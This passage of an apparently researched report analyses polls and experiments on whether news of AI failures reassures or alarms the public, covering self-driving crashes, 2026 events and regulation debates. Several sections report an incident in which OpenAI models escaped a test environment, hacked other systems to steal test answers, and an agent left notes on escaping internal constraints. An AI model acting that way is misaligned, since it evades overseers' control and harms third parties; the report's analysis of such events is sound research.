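None of these studies gave some people a story about AI failing and others a story about AI becoming more powerful, then measured fear of AI and support for safety rules in both groups. None compared the effects of telling people that AI is overhyped with those of telling them that it is advancing fast. Studies of the two fears also tend to measure different outcomes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on ways to warn people about errors in AI health information, but its main outcomes are trust and people's confidence in deciding whether to rely on the AI. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial that includes an index of support for AI regulation, but their videos explain whether technology replaces workers or complements them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety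 Majority* (2026) varied the wording of policy questions rather than people's beliefs about AI.

A suitable experiment would have four groups. One would read a neutral article, one about an AI failure, one about a new AI capability, and one about both. The articles should have the same length and source and concern the same system. The failure should be an ordinary blunder without any hint of deceit or escape, since those would suggest competence. Afterwards, everyone would rate how able AI is, how often it goes wrong, how much authority companies will give it, and how much they fear losing control of it. They would also say whether they supported particular rules, such as compulsory testing before release. Two comparisons matter most:

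effect of a failure by itself = fear after failure story − fear after neutral article

effect of a failure beside a success = fear after both stories − fear after capability story

A negative first result means the failure reassured people, and a positive one means it alarmed them. If the first result is negative and the second is close to zero, failures reassure people only until something reminds them of what AI can do. That would matter in practice because people often see news of AI's failures and breakthroughs in the same week.

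Such a study would not need to be enormous. Suppose that fear on a five-point scale has a standard deviation of 1.2, which is an assumption, and that the effect is 0.25 points, about the size of the effect of the catastrophe headlines on perceived capability. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, each group would need about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 361 people

Detecting a difference of 0.25 points between the two effects takes twice as many people per group, or about 2,900 in total. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for each of their experiments.

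The researchers could also show every participant the same AI failure and vary only the comment that follows it. Some would read an expert saying the blunder proves AI is overrated, and others would read an expert saying it proves nobody has AI under control. If the comment changed people's fear more than the failure did, their reaction to real failures would depend heavily on who explained the news to them first. Asking the same people again two weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

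## Whether news of AI incidents changes opinion

Researchers can't control who hears about a real AI incident, so they usually study its effect on public opinion by comparing polls taken before and after it. These comparisons are more realistic than experiments, because people heard about the incident from their usual sources and had time to discuss or forget it, but they are much worse at showing what caused a change in opinion.

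### What can spoil the comparison

AI incidents usually coincide with other news about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 38% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in December 2022, and 52% were by early August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the earlier survey, and it gained many millions of users over those eight months. In the same period, leading researchers signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and a judge ruled on the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*. Because the public saw evidence of AI's abilities, warnings about its power and examples of its blunders between the two surveys, the poll can't separate their effects on opinion.

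Pollsters also change their questions. In November 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do, while its later surveys asked only about AI. The new wording made little difference here, since the figure was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new one a year later, and the jump came afterwards.

Chance is the third problem, and two sample sizes are enough to check for it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65.4% of 1,330 US adults thought in February and March 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 67.9% of 1,320 adults thought so. Because Annenberg weighted the answers, its samples are less precise than simple random samples of the same size. It estimates that weighting multiplied the variance by 1.67 in the later survey. Using that figure for both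 surveys, the margin of error for the change is:

1.96 × √(1.67 × [0.654 × 0.346 ÷ 1,330 + 0.679 × 0.321 ÷ 1,320]) ≈ 0.046

The rise of 2.5 points is well inside the margin of 4.6 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, which allowed a more precise comparison. On average, they moved 3.4 points towards saying that the government had done too little (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1). The interval just includes zero, but it also includes a rise of several points, so the lack of a clear change in a poll after an incident doesn't show that the incident had no effect.

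A neater method compares people who answered a survey just before an unexpected event with people who answered it just after. Annenberg conducted its summer interviews in two batches, from 16 to 28 June and from 7 to 19 July, so they could be used this way for an event that fell between the two. But each batch had a margin of error of about 5 points, so only a shift of roughly 7 points or more could be distinguished from sampling error.

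### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer the longest record because their failures have happened in public, on known dates, for years. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), from the motoring organisation AAA, reports that after the crash, 73% of US drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017.

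AAA's samples are fairly small (1,010 adults in a survey covered by Kelley Blue Book), but two simple random samples of 1,000 would rarely differ by more than about 4 points through chance. The choice of starting point is a bigger problem. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) noted that 78% of drivers had been afraid in early 2017. Fear fell by 15 points within a year and then rose by 10. Anyone who compared early 2017 with spring 2018 would conclude that people had become less afraid, despite the death.

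| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Event since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber test car kills a pedestrian |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | Tesla pile-up in San Francisco |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian |
| 2025 | 61% | Waymo expands its robotaxi service |

If the Uber crash raised fear, the effect lasted about a year and was gone by 2022. Fear then rose by 13 points in a single year (Telematics Wire, *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*), more than it had risen after the Uber crash. Autoblog (2024) links this rise to a pile-up over Thanksgiving 2022 that a Tesla driver blamed on the car's "Full Self-Driving" software. That software needs a driver to supervise it, but Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports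 that 22% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot to drive a car without any supervision. These people may have judged fully self-driving cars by the failure of a less advanced product.

Fear of driverless cars did not rise after the Cruise accident, however. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars within weeks. AAA's next survey found slightly less fear than the year before, and the share of drivers who trusted the technology stayed at 9%. Autoblog pointed out that the few who had stopped being afraid were now unsure.

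The severity of an accident is a poor guide to how opinion will move, since the largest rise in fear followed a pile-up and there was no rise after the horrifying injury in the Cruise case. The Cruise case may have come too late to frighten many more people, because two-thirds were already afraid. AAA's figures may also change for reasons that have little to do with crashes.

By 2025 there were some signs of acceptance. AAA found that 13% of Americans would trust a self-driving car, up from 9%, and the radio station KQAK reported that 61% were afraid and 26% unsure. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), a better survey that sampled about 2,000 drivers a year from a probability panel, found that drivers had become significantly less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis, private cars,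 rental cars and buses. The results may differ because so many of AAA's respondents were unsure. They don't count as afraid, but they probably wouldn't be comfortable in a self-driving car either.

The foundation suggests that news coverage may have shaped these views, including reports of robotaxis that passed stopped school buses or drove through police scenes. It did not test this, and its own results suggest that crash news is only part of the explanation. Trust in partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays in charge, rose over the same years. It rose despite many headlines about crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which is one such system. Most newer cars now have these features, so many drivers have tried them, and their own uneventful trips may have influenced them more than the headlines did. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways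 rose too, so distrust of robotaxis evidently didn't spread to every vehicle that drives itself.

The foundation also surveyed 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. About 35% of them wanted less automation the second time, 23% wanted more, and the rest hadn't changed their preference, though these drivers don't necessarily represent the country. Among those who had wanted a fully self-driving car, 57% now preferred less automation, but people at the top of the scale can only move down. Similarly, 49% of those who had wanted no automation now wanted some.

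Few Americans have direct experience with robotaxis. In February 2026, 5% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they ever ride in a driverless car. Using a national survey of 8,567 adults, Batur and Pendyala (2026) estimated that about 7% had taken a ride. Even if all of these riders had lost their fear, the share of Americans who are afraid would have fallen by at most 5 to 7 points, and the first riders were probably not very afraid to begin with.

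People who live where Waymo operates do seem calmer about driverless cars. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas served by Waymo worried more about the safety of autonomous cars than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. However, Waymo chose those cities, and their residents may have been keener on new technology from the start. Still, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, remained sceptical of the cars' safety. A Gallup poll covered by the Miami Herald found that about 19% of Americans would own or lease a driverless car.

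Some of the opposition has nothing to do with crashes. According to a Mass Transit article about a San Francisco Chronicle poll on Waymo, the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton believes progressives' hostility may come from mistrust of corporations or distaste for AI. Templeton also recalled that people were once very scared of elevators, which used to have drivers too.

The fear in these surveys is mostly of incompetence. In the foundation's 2025 survey, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car would malfunction, and 68% said the same about hacking. A crash also gives people little reason to take comfort in the AI's weakness, because the car is already doing the driving. This record therefore can't show how people would respond to blunders by an AI with less power.

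### Incidents and warnings in 2026

Three events in 2026 happened close enough to repeated polls to allow a comparison. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos, which it considered too capable for general release, although nothing had gone wrong. By August, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, had also been reported. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and more warnings about AI followed.

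Only the Hugging Face case was an AI incident, and even there the model hacked successfully while failing to stay under control. All three stories add to the fear that AI is too capable. Ordinary blunders such as invented citations are reported steadily, so researchers can seldom compare polls from before and after a particular event. This makes it much harder to test how the public responds to news of AI's incompetence.

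Four organisations each asked the same questions before and after at least one of these events. Annenberg asked about regulation and AI's impact on the country over ten years. Pew Research Center asked about concern and excitement, and the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the desire for more regulation and the issues people want the president and Congress to put first.

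| Opinion | Before | After | Change in points | Events in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39.5% (Jun–Jul 2026) | −2.4 | Mythos |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 67.9% (Jun–Jul 2026) | +2.5 | Mythos |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (Jun 2025) | 52% (Jun 2026) | +2 | Mythos |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sep 2026) | −2 | All three |
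| There should be more regulation of AI | 60% (Dec 2025) | 66% (Oct 2026) | +6 | All three |
| AI is one of the top five issues | 7% (Dec 2025) | 21% (Oct 2026) | +14 | All three |

Each of the first four changes could be due to chance. News of Mythos therefore had no visible effect on general opinion, though it may have had an effect too small for these polls to detect.

Quinnipiac's comparison is the broadest because it spans all three events. Its March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar one, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, which makes a true rise of more than 3 points unlikely. But the question is about daily life, and someone could be horrified by a rogue AI agent without expecting it to affect their own. Quinnipiac University Poll also found wide concern about human survival in September. That question would be a better test,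 but the March release has no matching one.

No repeated poll question measures the effect of the Hugging Face incident alone. Annenberg's summer interviews ended on 19 July, so they missed any reaction that built up later in the summer. By the time of the autumn polls, the public had also heard about Coxon's resignation and the other warnings.

### Changes without an incident

The clearest rise in Quinnipiac's figures came before any of the three events. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. More than half of that increase may have come from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Pew found hardly any change between June 2025 and June 2026, perhaps because its respondents can say they are equally concerned and excited. The 37% who chose that answer could become more pessimistic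 without switching to another.

People have grown more afraid that AI will do people's jobs well enough to replace them. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March. In Pew's, the share expecting this over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup recorded a rise from 73% to 79% in the year to 2026, with an increase of 13 points among adults under 30. Quinnipiac also found in March that 76% thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, largely unchanged from the year before, so the gloom did not come from people noticing more errors. No single accident or warning accounts for the growing fear of job losses. People may be reacting to layoffs, to what they see AI do at work, or to forecasts in the media.

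Slower trends are similar. Research!America found that the share who agreed that AI presents significant risks, such as job loss or data abuse, rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, before Coxon resigned. Caution, a milder reaction, barely changed. In a survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 53% felt cautious about advances in AI in late 2024, and 54% did when YouGov (2026) asked in the days before Anthropic restricted Mythos.

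The largest change in Annenberg's survey was in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in four months, far more than chance would produce. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as part of their reason, and 64% gave water use. Annenberg's respondents did not become more negative about AI's effect on the country over the same four months, so opposition seems to have grown for reasons specific to data centres. The rise also shows that the survey could detect a large change in opinion.

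The share of Annenberg's respondents who had not used AI in the past month also rose, from 16% to 21%, but this change is harder to interpret. Summer breaks from school and university could explain some of the increase, but it was largest among people over 65, few of whom are students.

### After the September warnings

The warnings coincided with a jump in how urgent people thought AI was. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose slowly from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then reached 16% in September and 21% in early October. If each sample had about 1,000 people, the rise from August to October is far larger than chance would produce.

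Some of AI's gain may still have other causes. Candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections, and the issue had begun to climb before September. The Hugging Face story was also still new to many people. But the timing of the gain fits the warnings better than it fits Mythos, which was followed by months of slow growth.

People could change their priorities without changing their beliefs. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely, so this group was hardly more likely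 than other voters to treat AI as a priority. The September warnings may have persuaded some of them that a danger they already believed in needed attention soon.

The desire for more regulation grew more gradually. Navigator's figure rose by 6 points over ten months, but it can't show whether the rise came before or after the warnings. Quinnipiac had already found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Annenberg also found a small rise in the spring and summer. Together, the three polls suggest a slow climb that began well before the public had heard of Mythos or Coxon.

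Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents and warnings, so news of AI can't have affected them equally unless something else reassured conservatives at the same time.

The liberals' rise is also difficult to date. The same question found 43% of all adults concerned in November 2023 and 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs, so concern fell before it rose. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Party is not the same as ideology and the wording was different, but a political gap had evidently opened before the year's main events. The gap was wide by late September, when 53% of Democrats and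 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that YouGov's wording about the end of humanity probably biases the answers. This matters a good deal for the level of concern, but less for the trend if the bias stays constant. The bias could produce the gap only if it grew among liberals alone.

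Conservatives may distrust the people who warn about AI more than they doubt the danger. That would fit the Engagious focus groups, in which company heads' warnings did not persuade conservatives but the Hugging Face story horrified many participants. If this holds more widely, insiders' warnings would mainly change liberals' minds, while a vivid incident could change minds on both sides. The idea still needs a proper test.

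Some polls that followed the warnings can't measure their effect. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. The word "now" suggests a change, but only an earlier poll with the same question could establish one. The poll The Express Tribune reported two days earlier also followed warnings from industry figures, and majorities worried about AI's power might already have existed for months.

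### Who had heard the news

An incident can change opinion only among people who hear about it. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of people who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who had heard a great deal went from 27% to 23%. Whatever attention Mythos received, people did not report having heard more about AI than before.

Most people can miss news that dominates conversation in the AI industry, as most of Engagious's participants had missed the Hugging Face incident. The huge number of views Coxon's warning drew on X doesn't show how many Americans saw it, since one person can view a post several times and X has users worldwide.

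Asking people whether they have heard of a particular incident would help show whether it changed their opinion. If concern rose only among those who had heard of it, the incident would be a more likely cause than bad news about AI in general. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its failures. Interviewing the same people before and after the incident would solve most of that problem, and Annenberg has kept 93% of its respondents for a second survey.

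### When a weak AI has a powerful role

A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. It is the most serious recent case in which AI may have failed in a position of power. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military strike targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

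On the reassurance reading, an AI that can't tell a school from a military target is too weak to be dangerous. That conclusion would be absurd if the AI had helped to choose the target. In the formula for perceived danger, the military has already set "power" close to its maximum, so a higher perceived chance of error can only make the danger seem greater.

Quinnipiac polled Americans on military AI from 19 to 23 March, about three weeks into the war. They opposed using AI to select military targets, 51% to 36%, but split almost evenly on using it for surveillance, with 45% in favour and 44% against. Adults born in 1997 or later opposed AI targeting by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. Respondents were more opposed to the use where a mistake would kill someone directly, though some may object to a machine choosing targets however accurate it is.

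The poll can't show whether the strike turned anyone against military AI, because it asked about the practice rather than Minab and there is no earlier poll to compare it with. The dispute over the cause also makes a reaction harder to predict. People who blame an old map or a careless officer don't see the strike as an AI failure. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, spillover was much weaker when a person made the final decision. If the public believes that officers made the final decisions in Iran, it may hold the army responsible without changing its opinion of AI.

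## How public debate uses AI failures

People usually hear about an AI failure from someone who already has an opinion about AI. After the same accident, one commentator may say that the technology never worked, another that it needs ordinary safety rules, and another that nobody can control it. The main arguments differ on how powerful AI is and which rules it needs, but none implies that governments should leave it alone.

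### The argument that AI does not work as sold

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many AI products already in use do not work. They took a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies compiled by journalists, kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused harm, and tagged each by cause. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had design flaws, broke down in real conditions or could not do what their sellers promised. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy. The collection can't show how often AI fails, because journalists seldom write about products that work.

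Raji and colleagues argue that AI's critics too often believe its advertising. They call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", since AI has to work before it can work too well. This is close to the reassurance reading, except that they don't find AI's failures reassuring. Michigan gave a bad algorithm the power to accuse people of fraud, so the algorithm's flaws made it more dangerous.

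In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term that covers at least five kinds of automation, from approving loans to generating text. Using one name for all of them makes each seem smarter. Someone impressed by a fluent chatbot may be more willing to let a different program decide who gets social benefits. The shared name could also hurt the industry by encouraging people to judge every AI system by the failure of one.

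Bender and Hanna also object to "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will kill everyone. At a US Senate forum in 2023, participants gave estimates from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy and a distraction from cases like Porcha Woodruff's. Detroit police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition system matched her to footage of a car thief who was not visibly pregnant. A summary of their KQED interview describes people who promote AI and people who predict doom as two sides of the same coin.

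Thinking that AI is oversold can be a reason to regulate it. If a product works, regulators have to weigh its benefits against its harms, but Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading claims without proving that a company intended to deceive. Buyers can invoke warranties, and injured people can sue the maker of a defective product, although as of 2022 no such lawsuit over defective software had succeeded. They also discuss audits and product certification. All of these measures press sellers to show that their products work as claimed.

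Events since 2022 have weakened one part of the argument, the claim that fear of losing control of AI systems is premature because they don't work. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. The case for testing products has held up better, since lawyers are still submitting citations that chatbots invented.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

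Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that ordinary failures help to prevent catastrophic ones. In a famous thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an earlier stage, when someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

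More worryingly, an AI could behave well in tests and misbehave once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and think better AI can help detect it. They call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero.

They also warn against reading too much into a single product. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called it strange that interest in their essay surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, so they don't count a disappointing model as support for their view or a breakthrough as refuting it. A person who agrees with them could read about an AI blunder without becoming calmer or more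 afraid.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help society cope with many kinds of failure, including compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against hackers. They oppose licences for building powerful models and bans on releasing models that anyone can download, because they fear such rules would concentrate AI in a few companies, where one flaw could affect everybody. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a later essay in which they oppose emergency measures. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, they object that such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government processes.

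The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the assumption that organisations stop using systems that fail. According to Raji and colleagues, New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Its author thinks their policy conclusions may be correct anyway, partly because slowing AI down could leave defenders behind attackers.

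### The argument that failures show a lack of control

Many AI safety researchers think that failures show how little control companies have over what they build. They argue that developers can't reliably make a system pursue the intended goals, and that this matters more as systems become more capable. This argument doesn't require AI to be good at everything.

The Hugging Face incident is their best recent example. According to Casey Newton's Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), the OpenAI models broke in to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They began to escape on 9 July and attacked on 11 July, and OpenAI failed to notice for several days. Reuters reported that an agent had also left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were related to the attack.

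People who accept this argument tend to want rules aimed at the most powerful systems, since a warranty or a lawsuit after the fact would do little against the danger they have in mind. TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes Congressman Ted Lieu, who cited the incident when he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate serious cases, and more insight into how companies use AI internally. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence outright.

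An article from the University of Sydney offers a more mundane explanation of the Hugging Face incident, that the models were just trying to pass a test and found security loopholes, including one in their own test environment. It blames OpenAI for "a gross failure of security governance" and argues that talk of an agent "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the technology. But a system can do damage by exploiting loopholes even if it has nothing like a mind. Both sides agree that OpenAI was at fault, and the harder question is whether better security could contain much more capable models.

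Another reply is that most AI researchers worry more about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a study in which a team categorised thousands of researchers' written answers. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, which was not among the top ten concerns. The team acknowledges that its own judgement shaped the categories. The 3% also excludes researchers who take extinction seriously but worry more about something else.

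### The argument that dismissing AI is a false comfort

Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, divides AI's critics into people who think it "is fake and sucks" and people who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton accused the first group of focusing on what AI does badly while developers extend what it can do. Newton's main example was the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had mocked an early OpenAI model, GPT-2, for its arithmetic and its successor, GPT-3, for absurd solutions to everyday problems. By 2023, GPT-4 answered the same questions correctly. Newton feared that people who expected AI to collapse would not prepare for the harm it could do.

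The programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted a passage arguing that critics who call AI useless lose credibility with anyone whose own experience shows otherwise, and that this damages criticism of AI in general.

Marcus told Newton that companies may have trained their models on the examples he published, and that the models still failed on slight variations. He also doubted that progress would continue at the same rate, saying that "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't". In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained that Newton had never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf thought that AI was real but the hype was manufactured. Benjamin Riley, in a response that Willison (2024) shared, described at least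 nine groups of sceptics where Newton had seen one.

Newton was right that AI's current errors are a poor guide to its future abilities, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But those errors still matter because they harm people. Newton's division also understates how much the two sides agree, since both he and Marcus want a dedicated regulator for AI. Newton may also be biased, as he has disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

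### Why warnings can sound like advertising

AI companies have trouble warning the public about AI because they also sell it. In September 2026, Axios called AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Many users don't see what is so impressive about today's AI when companies say it will transform their lives. If companies say future AI will be far more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. Critics then hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Axios adds that companies work with new models weeks before release and see early training data months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that nobody outside the companies can check.

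In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose executives met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. In *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Hashim asks why Amodei proposes such timid policies if the danger is so extreme. He says this makes the warnings easy to dismiss as hype, but thinks dismissing them could be fatal if Amodei is right.

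A company can exaggerate a real danger, so its motives don't settle whether a warning is true. Evidence from outside the company is more useful. In the Hugging Face case, the victim confirmed the attack and described how it had defended itself. Newton also doubts that any publicity could be worth the damage to a company that has lost control of its product. But someone convinced that AI is all marketing can treat its blunders as proof of weakness and its feats as publicity stunts, which would make the view that AI's failures are reassuring very hard to change.

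### What the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 20,935 articles that described an effect of AI, then had a language model sort the negative effects into standard risk categories. They tested the first step on 300 articles they had labelled themselves, and GPT-4o scored 0.82 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

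Social, economic and environmental harms received the most coverage overall. Left-leaning American outlets also covered these harms most, while right-leaning ones gave the most attention to malicious use. Conservative and liberal readers may therefore learn to associate AI with different dangers. However, the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so the sample overrepresents free news.

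*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covered 27 countries and found a similar emphasis on harm to society. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk, but fourth in Europe. Both studies predate the warnings of 2026, and coverage may look very different now.

Neither study shows whether journalists present AI's failures as signs of weakness or of danger. Allaham and colleagues used categories that put AI that lacks ability and AI that pursues its own goals under one broad heading, so counting articles cannot separate the two fears. It also doesn't show what readers conclude from the articles.

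### What ordinary people say

Many commentators suspect that warnings about AI are insincere, but the public is less sure. SmarterArticles reports that in a mid-September poll of 2,064 American adults by Public First for Politico, about half said that the AI leaders issuing warnings genuinely believed them. The other half must include people with no opinion as well as people who doubt the leaders' sincerity.

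For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions from 23 March to 3 April, then transcribed and categorised their spoken answers. The largest group, 33%, had mixed feelings but were concerned. A few respondents said without prompting that even AI's builders did not seem to be in control. When asked whether they trusted Elon Musk to manage AI's risks, several pointed out the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

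Interviewers for Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) told respondents that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, and asked how they felt about it. More people supported the practice than opposed it, perhaps because the question emphasised AI's speed. But several expressed alarm, citing the bombing of a girls' school as evidence that AI targeting was already failing. A 34-year-old Republican thought the idea seemed good in practice but wondered which other civilians might die because of AI's calculations.

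The angriest answers were about Grok, Musk's chatbot. Slingshot told respondents that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. Many blamed Musk personally, and one woman wanted the whole company in jail. This fits the experiments in which people blamed a company more readily than its machine.

The social media reactions that Newton collected were more dismissive. After he posted about the notes left by OpenAI's agent, some Bluesky users called the affair a marketing pitch. Others said that a program cannot have intentions, or that the models were imitating hacker stories in their training data. Newton replied that a company whose data is being stolen will hardly care whether the thief is conscious. These users mostly disputed that the attack revealed anything new about AI, rather than arguing that AI was too clumsy to be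 dangerous. Newton chose which replies to quote, so they don't show how common such views are, even on Bluesky.

Participants in the focus groups run by Engagious distrusted the industry but did not dismiss the danger. They rejected many of the claims in a script promoting AI, such as its promises of better health and a stronger economy. But many took the Hugging Face story seriously, and it reminded participants of films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted the comparison.

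## How the two fears bear on support for safety regulation

Large majorities of Americans want rules for advanced AI, and either fear could be a reason. Someone who thinks AI makes too many mistakes may want companies to test it before release, and so may someone who thinks it is becoming too powerful. Pollsters have learned much more about how many people support rules than about why. Even the size of the majority depends on the alternative a question offers.

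### Rules, a ban or no regulation

The most detailed American figures come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them from opt-in panels, weighted their answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. AIPI puts the margin of error at 4.2 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. The survey is therefore about as precise as a much smaller random sample:

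(1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.042)² ≈ 544 people

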